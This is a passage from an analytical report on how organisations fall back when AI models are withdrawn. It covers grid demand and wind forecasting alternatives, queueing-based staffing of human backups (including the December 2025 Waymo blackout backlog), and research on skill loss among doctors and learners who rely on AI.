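Averaging several forecasts is often safer than picking one. If two forecasts have the same standard deviation of error, and their errors have correlation r, the error of their average has a standard deviation √((1 + r)/2) times as large. Averaging therefore reduces the standard deviation by 13% when r = 0.5, but by only 3% when r = 0.9. The correlation may be close to 0.9 when two companies start from the same weather forecast. ERCOT averages seven machine-learning models in its tools for battery charge and large flexible loads, so it could drop one faulty model and keep the other six, though a bad data feed could still affect all seven.

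### A physics-based weather model

Some forecasts now depend on AI models of the weather. If an operator has to withdraw one of these models, it can use a physics-based model, which divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. National weather services have run such models for decades. The operator then needs a formula, fitted to data from past years, to estimate demand in megawatts from the temperature, hour and day of the week.

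It also needs a curve that turns wind speed into power. Over much of a turbine's range, power rises with roughly the cube of wind speed, so a speed forecast that is 10% too high makes the power forecast about a third too high. NESO blamed errors in day-ahead wind speed forecasts for its three worst wind power forecasts in July, when the daily error reached about 8% of capacity. On such days, replacing the AI that converts weather into power with a plain curve might make little difference, because most of the error comes from the weather forecast. An operator can check this by rerunning old forecasts with the weather that actually occurred, since any remaining error comes from the conversion.

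### Similar days and persistence

A similar-day forecast needs no model. The operator finds past days with the same season, day of the week and expected weather, and averages their demand hour by hour. Unusual events can make those days less comparable. During the 2026 World Cup, British demand fell during play and rose at half-time and full-time, although NESO says this had little effect on the overall accuracy of its forecasts.

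Persistence is simpler still, and assumes that demand will repeat itself:

Forecast(t) = actual(t − 24 hours)

Using a lag of 168 hours instead of 24 compares a Monday with the previous Monday. NESO publishes its day-ahead forecast between 9 and 10 a.m., before today's evening peak, so a persistence forecast of tomorrow's evening peak would have to use yesterday's. Assuming that wind output will stay at its current level works fairly well for the next hour but badly for a day ahead.

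The same October days in Texas show how badly persistence can fail. Peak demand fell from 62,720 MW on October 28 to below 52,000 MW on October 29, after Houston turned much cooler. A persistence forecast would have been more than 10.7 GW too high at the peak, an error of over 20%. That would mostly have wasted money on unneeded plants. An equally large rise in demand would have left Texas more than 10 GW short.

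An experienced operator would have seen the cool weather coming and lowered the forecast by hand. Human judgment is the last fallback, but it works best as a correction to another fallback. CAISO's daily report has a column for these manual adjustments.

### How much reserve a worse forecast needs

Suppose demand is 40 GW and the AI forecast has a mean absolute error (the average size of a miss in either direction) of 1.5%, or 0.6 GW, while a simpler forecast has an error of 3%, or 1.2 GW. If errors follow a normal distribution centered on zero, the standard deviation is √(π/2), or about 1.25, times the mean absolute error, which is 0.75 GW for the AI forecast and 1.5 GW for the simpler one. An operator that holds three standard deviations of reserve needs about 2.3 GW with the AI forecast and 4.5 GW with the simpler one. With either forecast, demand would still exceed the forecast by more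 than the reserve in about 24 half-hours a year, unless the operator corrected the forecast during the day.

Very large errors are more common in practice than a normal distribution predicts, partly because the average mixes easy days with hard ones. Suppose the AI forecast's average error is 0.5 GW on nine days in ten and 1.5 GW on the tenth. The overall average is still 0.6 GW, but 2.3 GW of reserve now falls short in about 200 half-hours a year, nearly all of them on the hard days. Large errors also occur when one cause affects many generators at once, as when a bank of cloud arrives early and cuts the output of every solar panel beneath it.

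Watt-Logic, an independent energy consultant's blog, calculated that NESO's day-ahead forecast error averaged 800 MW in the first half of 2026 and reached 5.5 GW on March 29. If the errors were normally distributed, one that large would occur less than once in a thousand years. Watt-Logic gives no cause, but the clocks went forward that day, which can cause errors in any forecast based on the previous day's hours.

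An operator using a simple forecast should therefore set its reserve according to the kind of day it expects, holding more when the weather is about to change. ERCOT calculates its reserve needs once a year and says this approach can sometimes underestimate them. A figure calculated in January would also be based on the accuracy of the forecast in use then, so it would be too low if the operator had to switch to a simpler forecast in July.

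### What extra reserve costs

In the 40 GW example, the simpler forecast requires an extra 2.25 GW of reserve. At an assumed price of £10 per megawatt per hour, this would cost £540,000 a day. NESO spent £302 million on balancing the British grid in July 2026, or about £9.7 million a day, so the extra reserve would increase that spending by 5 or 6%, which would be tolerable for a few weeks.

Electricity prices rise when supply is scarce, which is also when a forecast error is most dangerous. Young (2026) reports in *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system* that British wholesale prices went above £500 per megawatt-hour during the June heatwave. The July average was about £107. When supply is scarcest, there may be no spare plants to provide reserve at any price.

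A grid operator can enlarge its buffer quickly, before it understands a problem. NESO's *Operational Transparency Forum* (2026) reports that unexpected swings in power were pushing frequency outside its normal range. So NESO bought an extra 200 to 400 MW of fast automatic response from June 17 while it kept looking for the cause. An operator that doubts its AI forecast could do the same while it investigates.

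### The evening of June 23, 2026

Six days later, the British grid came under strain. According to Watt-Logic, demand ran above the day-ahead forecast from 8 a.m. and exceeded it by more than 1,500 MW in the late afternoon. NESO must hold 1,400 MW in reserve against the loss of its largest single source of power. Between 6:30 and 8:30 p.m., frequency fell below 49.8 Hz several times, and NESO cut exports to the Netherlands and France. Industry sources told Watt-Logic that NESO had already called on every available plant. The next day NESO issued its first summer Electricity Margin Notice, a request for the market to offer more capacity.

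Watt-Logic blames the forecast, but no official finding has said so. By its own account, the error was smaller in the evening, when the frequency fell, and NESO updates its forecasts during the day but does not publish the updates. Wind output was also low. In its *Terms of Reference for Review of Energy System Operation* (2026), Ofgem asked NESO to establish the causes, review the control room's decisions and check whether its records were good enough to explain those decisions. Business Quarter's *NESO chief resigns amid governance scrutiny* (2026) reports that regulatory investigations were still running when NESO's chief executive resigned on December 4.

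The request about records matters for any fallback that depends on judgment. If an operator changes a forecast by hand and nobody writes down why, the company can't tell afterwards whether the change helped.

### When forecasting and control-room tools fail

NESO was moving its IT to a separate system that summer, and in July its older forecasting tools had numerous technical faults. One demand forecast and four wind forecasts were late or missing. NESO listed IT problems among the causes of error on two of its three worst days for demand forecasting, when the average errors were 1,601 MW and 1,324 MW. The move also delayed the machine-learning models that will replace the older tools. Once those models are running, the older tools would be an obvious fallback, but only if someone keeps them in better working order than they were that summer.

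NESO reported no unplanned outages of its two critical control systems from April to July. That count covers only the total loss of either system, so it excludes the forecasting faults. For 206 minutes on July 7, NESO took down components that schedule and dispatch power plants so it could do maintenance. It had warned the industry a week earlier, and that day it checked with its control rooms that conditions were suitable.

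Failures at a bad moment can be far more serious. On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official investigation found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed that afternoon and its operators didn't notice for more than an hour. At MISO, the regional grid operator, an analyst repairing a tool that estimates the state of the grid had turned off its automatic runs and forgotten to turn them back on. No AI was involved, but both mistakes could easily happen while an AI model is being withdrawn.

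A backup can also be out of service when the main system fails. The *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes a company that had moved some communication circuits onto its fiber-optic path during planned work on its microwave path. The fiber path then failed, which affected the monitoring and control of several substations. Extra reserve can cover a bad forecast, but it can't replace lost monitoring at a substation.

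### Guidance on AI in control rooms

The most direct official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine security agencies from seven countries published together. It covers systems that control physical equipment, including power grids. The agencies tell operators to set thresholds at which they will return to non-AI systems, to add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and incident plans, and to list every component that relies on the AI. On a grid, the list might show that the program that calculates reserves uses the same AI forecast that operators would withdraw in a fallback.

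The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it. It is voluntary and leaves the thresholds to each operator. Choosing a threshold is hard. PJM exceeded its 3% benchmark for forecast error on five days in May 2025, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Operating Committee Briefs* (2025). A rule that withdrew the model after any day above 3% would have acted about once a week that month. A better rule would be to compare the model with a simple forecast over the same days, and withdraw the model if the simple forecast was repeatedly more accurate.

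Security rules also limit which fallbacks are available. ERCOT says the definitions in NERC's security standards may need revision before it can properly use cloud computing for critical systems. A replacement forecast that runs only in a vendor's cloud may therefore be hard to connect at short notice.

### Whether the grid is the easiest service to back up

On an ordinary day, grid forecasting is probably the easiest of the four services to back up. The last forecast stays useful for some hours, other companies sell replacements, and the operator learns within a day how wrong each forecast was. Reserve capacity covers moderate errors whatever their cause. Triage has no equivalent, because an extra nurse can shorten the queue but doesn't correct a wrong triage level a colleague has already assigned. Grid forecasting's advantage shrinks when the next day is unlike any in the records.

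Storms show the limits of simpler forecasts most clearly, because a plain average of similar days can't predict record demand. In the Texas storm of February 2021, demand reached 69 GW, compared with 57 GW for a typical winter peak and 67 GW for the extreme case (Kroposki 2025, *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*). Storms can also push demand below the forecast, as happened at PJM in late January 2026, according to RTO Insider's *load forecast error*. Smith and Kimmel report that PJM's average error for that month was still only 1.73%, so a low monthly average can include a few days with large errors. ERCOT uses an additional deep-learning model for some extreme weather, and losing that model would do the most harm in a storm.

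Rapid growth in solar power makes yesterday's demand a poor predictor of today's, even in mild weather. On July 12, 2026, British solar output peaked at 15.8 GW, and the demand left for the transmission grid fell to 12.9 GW, the lowest of the month. A 10% error in the solar forecast would have been about 1.6 GW, or 12% of the remaining demand. If cloud had halved solar output the next day, a persistence forecast would have missed by nearly 8 GW from the change in solar alone. NESO calls solar the largest influence on its demand error and says its new solar models do well under clear or fully overcast skies but need improvement when conditions change.

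New data centers cause a different problem because past demand records don't include them. If 1 GW of them have connected since last summer, a forecast based on a similar day from last summer will be up to 1 GW too low. Adding the capacity that developers have requested may overstate demand. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM lowered its near-term forecast of peak demand in January 2026, partly because it had begun to vet requests from data centers and other large users more strictly. Some large users also cut their consumption when prices rise, so their demand can fall suddenly on a day that otherwise looks normal. An operator using a similar-day forecast should add the measured demand of sites that have connected since that day, and phone the largest sites each morning to ask how much power they plan to use.

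## How many people a human fallback needs

When a support department or dispatch center falls back on people, it can use only those who know the work and are close at hand. It usually needs far more of them than it has on shift, because it planned the shift around the work the model doesn't handle. Queueing theory gives a reasonable estimate of how many people it needs.

### Load and waiting time

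In a hypothetical support department that receives 1,000 contacts an hour, the model settles 700 and staff handle the other 300 at six minutes each. The offered load on staff is the arrival rate (300 an hour) multiplied by the handling time (a tenth of an hour), which is 30. This is the average number of people who would be busy if nobody had to wait.

Thirty people would not be enough, because contacts come in bursts. Time that staff spend idle in a quiet minute is lost, and only spare staff can work off the queue that builds up in a busy one. Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003), in *Telephone Call Centers*, describe the formula that most call centers use to decide how many spare staff to have. It is called Erlang C. For N staff and an offered load of R, the chance that a caller has to wait is:

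C = A / (B + A), where A = (Rᴺ / N!) × N / (N − R) and B = 1 + R + R²/2! + … + Rᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!

The average wait, counting callers who don't wait at all, is then:

Average wait = C × handling time / (N − R)

For the support department, with a load of 30, the formula gives these results:

| Staff | Share of time busy | Chance of waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 97% | 80% | 4 min 48 s |
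| 32 | 94% | 63% | 1 min 53 s |
| 33 | 91% | 49% | 59 s |
| 34 | 88% | 38% | 34 s |
| 36 | 83% | 21% | 13 s |

The department employs 34 people per shift, who can handle 340 contacts an hour. Removing three of them would cut the staff by 9% but make the average wait more than eight times as long. This is because the number of spare staff, N − R in the second formula, would fall from four to one. That alone multiplies the wait by four, and the chance of having to wait also roughly doubles. Gans and colleagues show the same steep curve in records covering 3,867 hours at a small call center in 1999.

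A model that gets slightly worse can therefore cause long waits before anyone withdraws it. If it settled 670 contacts an hour instead of 700, staff would receive 330, and the average wait would rise from 34 seconds to nearly five minutes.

Small teams are even more sensitive. Suppose ten patients an hour reach a triage desk with one nurse, who spends four minutes on each with the model's help. The average wait is eight minutes. If she needs five minutes per patient without the model, the average wait rises to 25 minutes. A second nurse would cut it to about one minute.

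Erlang C assumes that callers arrive independently at a steady average rate, that many calls are short and a few are long, and that staff answer calls in the order they arrive. It also assumes that nobody gets a busy signal, hangs up or calls again. These assumptions are tolerable on an ordinary afternoon, but several of them fail when an AI model goes down.

### Three hours without the model

When the department withdraws the model, all 1,000 contacts an hour go to the staff, and the load rises from 30 to 100. Erlang C does not apply with 34 staff, because it requires the number of staff to exceed the load. The staff handle 340 contacts an hour, so the queue grows by 660 an hour and reaches 1,980 after three hours. Someone who joins then and stays in the queue will wait nearly six hours to reach a person.

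Then the model comes back. Staff again receive 300 new contacts an hour and can handle 340, which leaves 40 an hour for the backlog. If only people can clear it, that takes 1,980 / 40, or about 50 hours. A department that is open ten hours a day would need a working week. In general:

Recovery time = length of outage × shortfall per hour / spare capacity per hour

Here the ratio is 660 / 40, so each hour without the model takes 16.5 hours to recover from. Even a ten-minute outage leaves a backlog that takes nearly three hours to clear. If staff take contacts strictly in order, almost 15,000 people who get in touch after the model is back will also wait behind the backlog.

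To keep the average wait near its usual 34 seconds throughout, the department would need about 105 people, three times as many as it has. A quick way to estimate such numbers is the square-root rule, which van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017), in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*, use to explain why large queues run efficiently:

Staff = R + β√R

β sets the quality of service. With 34 people for a load of 30, β is 0.73. The same β gives 107 people for a load of 100, and the chance of waiting, calculated with Erlang C, would still be 38%. The larger team needs only seven spare people to absorb random bursts, compared with four before, so nearly all of the 73 added people do the model's work.

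The six-minute handling time is the least certain figure in the example. Models tend to settle the easy contacts, which a person might also handle quickly. If those 700 took three minutes each, the load would be 65, and about 70 people could handle it. But if staff also relied on the model to find account records or draft replies, every contact might take longer than six minutes. A department can check by timing people as they handle a few hundred of the model's usual contacts.

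### Callers who ring again

Real callers also hang up and try again. If half of the 660 people who got no answer in the first hour ring back in the second, the department will log 1,330 calls in that hour, although only 1,000 of them are new. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studied redialing at four call centers for SNAP, the US food assistance program. Erlang-A, the usual formula that allows for hanging up, does not include redialing. Staffing estimates from a model that did include it were significantly higher, and the gap was largest at the centers whose real waiting times Erlang-A could not reproduce. People who need benefits to buy food may redial more persistently than people with a question about a bill, so a company should measure its own redial rate.

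### Call-backs, sorting and extra staff

Offering to call people back stops much of the redialing and lets staff move the work to a quieter time, though it doesn't reduce the number of cases. Suppose only 100 contacts an hour need a person on Sunday and all 34 staff are at work. They can handle another 240 cases an hour, which clears the 1,980 in a little over eight hours. Some of those customers will have solved the problem by then.

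Sorting contacts by urgency greatly shortens the wait for a small number of urgent callers. If 100 of the 1,000 contacts an hour are urgent and staff always take those first, an urgent caller waits about 15 seconds on average, even though every member of staff is busy. The other 900 share the remaining staff time, and the backlog grows as fast as before. Sorting stops working once urgent contacts alone exceed 340 an hour, so a definition of "urgent" that covers half of all callers is too broad. Having staff spend 30 seconds sorting each contact would occupy more than eight of the 34 staff, which is a good reason to use a menu or form instead.

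Extra staff make the largest difference, especially if they stay after the model returns. The table compares several changes, each made alone, for the same three-hour outage. The row on fixed answers uses the 45% success rate from the earlier support-script example.

| Change | Waiting after three hours | Hours to clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,980 | 49.5 |
| The returning model settles 70% of the backlog | 1,980 | 14.9 |
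| Fixed answers settle 450 contacts an hour during the outage | 630 | 15.8 |
| 30 on-call staff start after one hour and leave when the model returns | 1,380 | 34.5 |
| The same 30 stay until the backlog is gone | 1,380 | 4.1 |

The second row applies only if people trust the model again. They probably will after an outage, but after a run of wrong answers that may take days.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

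The best public record of machines requesting more human help than was available comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A total of 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

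Waymo (2026) gave state regulators a timeline of the blackout. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55. By 11 p.m. it had logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Not all were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases, according to a summary of a March 2026 city hearing on the blackout by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

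*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes how this affected emergency services. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and a dispatcher who phoned Waymo to have it moved was still on hold ten minutes later. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Suspending the service didn't end the problem quickly, since the city received most of its reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m.

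Meanwhile, the dispatchers had more of their own work. They received 3,978 emergency calls that day, 43% above the average of 2,785, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. The same blackout had lengthened the queues for Waymo's remote assistants, its hotline and 911, and people stuck in one queue were adding to the others.

Requests for help peak together because they have a common cause, so staffing for average demand leaves too few people at the peak. Suppose each of 800 cars asks for help once every four hours and each answer takes a minute. That keeps just over three people busy. If every car starts asking once every ten minutes, the number rises to 80. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000. Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how many assistants it had that evening,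 so outsiders can't calculate how short of staff it was.

Staff numbers may not have been the only problem. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage would by itself. He notes that some taxis were blocking others, so assistants may have needed to free particular cars first. He calls this speculation, but Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created a system for ranking such problems. Philip Koopman, who studies self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

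Waymo responded largely by reducing the number of questions its cars ask. Its director of product management told the hearing that it can now mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there can cross dark intersections without asking an assistant (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). An alert also warns the company when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. A support department can similarly post one notice that answers the question most of its callers are about to ask. Others want more people as well. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. At the hearing, Waymo would not say when it would add capacity.

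The cars' models stayed in service that evening and requested help more often, so the blackout is evidence about surges in demand, not about the loss of an AI. But both can happen at once. If contacts to the support department rose by 43% during its outage, as San Francisco's emergency calls did, the shortfall would be 1,090 an hour instead of 660, and 3,270 people would be waiting after three hours.

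### Dispatch centers on paper

Emergency dispatchers have lost their computers often enough to show what working by hand requires, although the best-documented case is old and involved no AI. On October 26, 1992, the London Ambulance Service switched to a new dispatch system, which soon lost track of where the ambulances were. The official inquiry found in 1993 that duplicate reports and repeat calls from people still waiting had increased the number of calls. On the afternoon of October 27, the control room went back to assigning ambulances by hand, while still taking calls on the computer. It also put more call-takers on each shift. This worked reasonably well for about a week. Early on November 4, the system froze, its backup failed to take over, and staff moved entirely to paper.

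Those dispatchers had worked by hand until the week before. Staff at a center that had been automated for years would lack that recent practice. A failure can also come when demand is high. London's dispatch computers failed again in the first hour of January 1, 2017, on one of the busiest nights of the year, and staff recorded calls with pen and paper for nearly five hours.

An emergency center whose AI tools take 40% of its non-emergency calls faces a smaller increase in work when the tools fail than the support department, where the work more than triples. But the center can tolerate much less waiting. Emergency centers have published little about whether they cut jobs after adopting these tools.

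### Staffing after automation

Support departments have cut fewer people than they expected to. In an October 2025 survey of 321 service leaders, Gartner (2025) found that only 20% had reduced their number of agents because of AI. Some companies that made such cuts are hiring again. The payments company Klarna began recruiting human agents again in 2025, after its chief executive acknowledged that relying on a chatbot to cut costs had gone too far. An Associated Press article that KSL published in October 2026 describes this and other reversals, but nobody knows how common they are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) mentions studies in which roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some or regretted the decision. Gartner (2026), which sells advice on the subject, predicts that half of the companies that attributed cuts to AI will rehire for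 similar work by 2027.

Rehiring can correct a bad staffing decision, but it is far too slow to help when a model is withdrawn. Gans and colleagues report that hiring and training a call-center agent takes two or three months, and sometimes much longer, and that many centers lose more than half of their staff each year. At 50% annual turnover, a department of 105 people that stopped replacing leavers would shrink to 34 in about 20 months, without any layoffs and perhaps without anyone deciding to give up the human fallback.

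### The cost of standby

A human fallback that covers all of the model's work cancels the saving that justified the model, because people must be paid to wait. The example department saves 71 posts per shift by using its model, so full cover would mean keeping 71 people idle on every shift. At an assumed $30 an hour, around the clock, they would cost $18.7 million a year. If the model were out of use for 20 hours a year, each of those hours would cost more than $900,000 to cover, which no company would pay to answer billing questions promptly.

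Partial cover is much cheaper, and 30 on-call staff can shorten the recovery from 50 hours to four, as in the earlier example. Keeping them idle on shift would cost $7.9 million a year. Paying them 15% of their wage to stay reachable at home would cost about $1.2 million, or $1.8 million if only two in three respond and the department has to sign up 45. Their wages for working during a three-hour outage and its aftermath would add about $5,500.

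*A service system with on-demand agent invitations* (2014) analyzes a version of this in which a contact center invites experts to log in remotely when it needs them. In its mathematical model, waits become negligible for both customers and experts as the center grows. A department has to find out for itself whether enough people will accept an invitation at 3 a.m.

The cheapest reserve is usually people who are already at work on something else. Gans and colleagues give the example of a center that always has 100 agents on the phones but employs 200, each of whom spends half the day on other work. It could nearly double its capacity within minutes by postponing meetings, training and paperwork. The reserve may be growing, because Gartner (2026) found that nearly 80% of service organizations plan to move at least some agents into new roles. Former agents can help only if they keep their system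 access and stay in practice. They don't need to know everything, because most of the extra contacts when the model is withdrawn are the simple ones it used to resolve. The department can give those to the reserve and leave the difficult cases to its regular staff.

Several companies can also share a contractor's pool of agents, which is very efficient for random bursts of demand. By the square-root rule, ten departments with a load of 100 each need 73 spare people in total if they work separately, but only 23 if they combine. This calculation assumes that the departments' busy moments are unrelated. If all ten rent the same model and it goes down, they will all need the pool at once, and it will be short by hundreds of people. A company buying this cover should ask which AI provider the contractor's other clients use, and how many agents the contract guarantees if all the clients need them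 at once.

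## How well people work once the model is gone

Even when enough people are on shift, they may not do the work well without the model. A triage nurse with twenty years' experience may need practice after two years of following a model's recommendations. A nurse who joined last year may never have chosen a triage level without a model, and would need teaching. A support agent who takes over a half-finished chat may be fully skilled but need to be told what the assistant has already promised the customer.

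### What automation research found before AI

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments. When the machine did more of a task, people performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. Performance after a failure was most likely to suffer if the machine had been choosing what to do, not just analyzing information. This suggests that people would depend more on a model that recommends a triage level than on one that only displays a patient's probability of admission. But these experiments are short, so they mainly show how people cope with a sudden failure and are weaker evidence of how years of automation affect a skill.

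Some parts of a skill last longer than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they seldom practiced. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. Without the model, a triage nurse may likewise take a pulse as well as ever but be slower to suspect that a patient who looks well is seriously ill.

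### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most direct evidence on whether using AI erodes people's skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which they find at least one adenoma.

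*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for detecting polyps in late 2021. The system switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system's introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The share of colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

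AI may not have caused the whole fall. The centers did 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Poland had suspended its screening program, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that busier or more tired doctors might have found less. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Those times would have helped show whether they were hurrying.

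The results with AI also raise doubts. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of AI-assisted procedures, which is lower than their rate before they had AI, although chance could explain the difference. Randomized trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. A heavier workload, a change in patients, or a general loss of attention that AI only partly made up for would explain why detection was low both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because doctors in them were already doing worse on their unassisted procedures.

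The doctors continued to find about 6 advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 procedures. That is somewhat reassuring, but they found only about 90 in total, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of any type that looked 5 mm or larger.

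The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, so AI helped them while it was on. Once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors, the less experienced group's rate after AI was almost the same as before it. The group's unadjusted rate was higher after AI largely because three doctors with below-average rates did only 14 to 25 procedures each in that phase.

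The table compares the two studies. An odds ratio below 1 means doctors found less after using AI. The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted procedures | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| When doctors worked unassisted | On some days, while using AI on others | After the AI had gone |
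| What counted as a detection | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp that looked 5 mm or larger |
| Experienced doctors' rate | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio for experienced doctors | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Their intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so both are compatible with a modest loss. At the low end of the Norwegian interval, the experienced doctors' rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, so it could not detect a loss confined to those.

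Timing may explain much of the remaining difference. The Polish doctors had often used AI within the previous few days. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their last-phase procedures an average of about four months after their procedures with AI. If their detection rate had dipped for a week and then recovered, the average would hardly have changed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose, since AI had not raised their detection rate.

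The Polish study more closely matches a hospital that withdraws a model at 6 p.m., because the doctors in that study had been using AI recently. The Norwegian trial is the better guide to the following months. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. It is reasonable to expect somewhat worse work in the first days and to measure how long the decline lasts. Neither the Polish study nor the Norwegian trial tested triage nurses, dispatchers or support agents.

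### Staff who never learned the manual method

The Norwegian trial accepted only doctors who had already done at least 100 colonoscopies, so every participant had learned the job without AI. Most people in studies of losing access to a chatbot had also learned their jobs without AI. ChatGPT had been public for four months when Italy blocked it in 2023, and the programmers whose output barely changed had all learned to program before it existed.

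Experiments with learners are less encouraging. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 while practicing mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming tool. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later test without it, while those who had worked alone averaged 67%.

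In 2016, the electronic system that delivered blood test results at a large English teaching hospital failed for three weeks. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, interviewed 16 staff a few months later. Junior doctors struggled without routine results. Most consultants were unperturbed, and one surgeon welcomed the return to "clinical intuition and common sense". Several consultants put their calm down to having trained when large batteries of tests were not available.

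The two groups differed in authority as well as training. Consultants can decide that a test is unnecessary, whereas a junior doctor may fear blame for skipping it. The junior doctors also said that some consultants were much less comfortable than others. These are people's own accounts, so they don't show whether the confident consultants made better decisions.

The people who once did the work without the model also gradually leave. If a department replaces a fifth of its nurses each year, regardless of how long they have served, only a third of those who worked there before the model will remain after five years. At a call center that loses half its staff each year, only 3% will remain. A fallback that worked well in a model's first year may therefore be much weaker by the fifth, even if nobody has changed the written plan.

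### Three emergency departments without records

Computer failures are the nearest thing hospitals have to a field test of losing an AI model. Staff have to switch suddenly to paper methods they rarely practice (Larsen, Rao and Sasangohar, *Understanding the scope of downtime threats*). In November 2017, a Swedish county was without its electronic health records for a total of 96 hours, about half of it for a planned update and the rest because of an unexpected breakdown afterward. Wretborn, Ekelund and Wilhelms were already measuring workload at the county's emergency departments, so they could compare the failure with normal days (*Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown*, 2019).

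| Hospital | Backup list of patients | Extra staff | Usual median stay | Median stay during the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linköping | Shared digital list | A doctor, a nurse and an assistant nurse | 3 h 56 min | 4 h 15 min |
| Norrköping | None | One doctor, daytime only | 3 h 34 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Motala | Whiteboard | One doctor for triage, daytime only | 2 h 47 min | 2 h 51 min |

Norrköping, the only department without a backup list, did by far the worst. Its ratio of patients to beds more than doubled, from 0.71 to 1.59, although no more patients than usual arrived. A whiteboard may have made a large difference in Motala, but that department is also small enough for staff to see most of it at a glance. With only three departments, the study can't separate the effects of the lists, the extra staff and the buildings.

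The length of patients' stays in Motala hardly changed, but staff had to work harder to achieve that. They rated their workload 4 or higher on a six-point scale in 41% of assessments, up from 23%. A manager who looked only at waiting times would have missed the extra effort. Staff may be able to keep up that effort for four days but not for a month.

The conditions were also fairly favorable. The departments had known about the planned update for more than a month, and their staff had just used the backup routines when the unexpected breakdown began. A sudden failure without this preparation would probably have been worse.

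### Errors on paper

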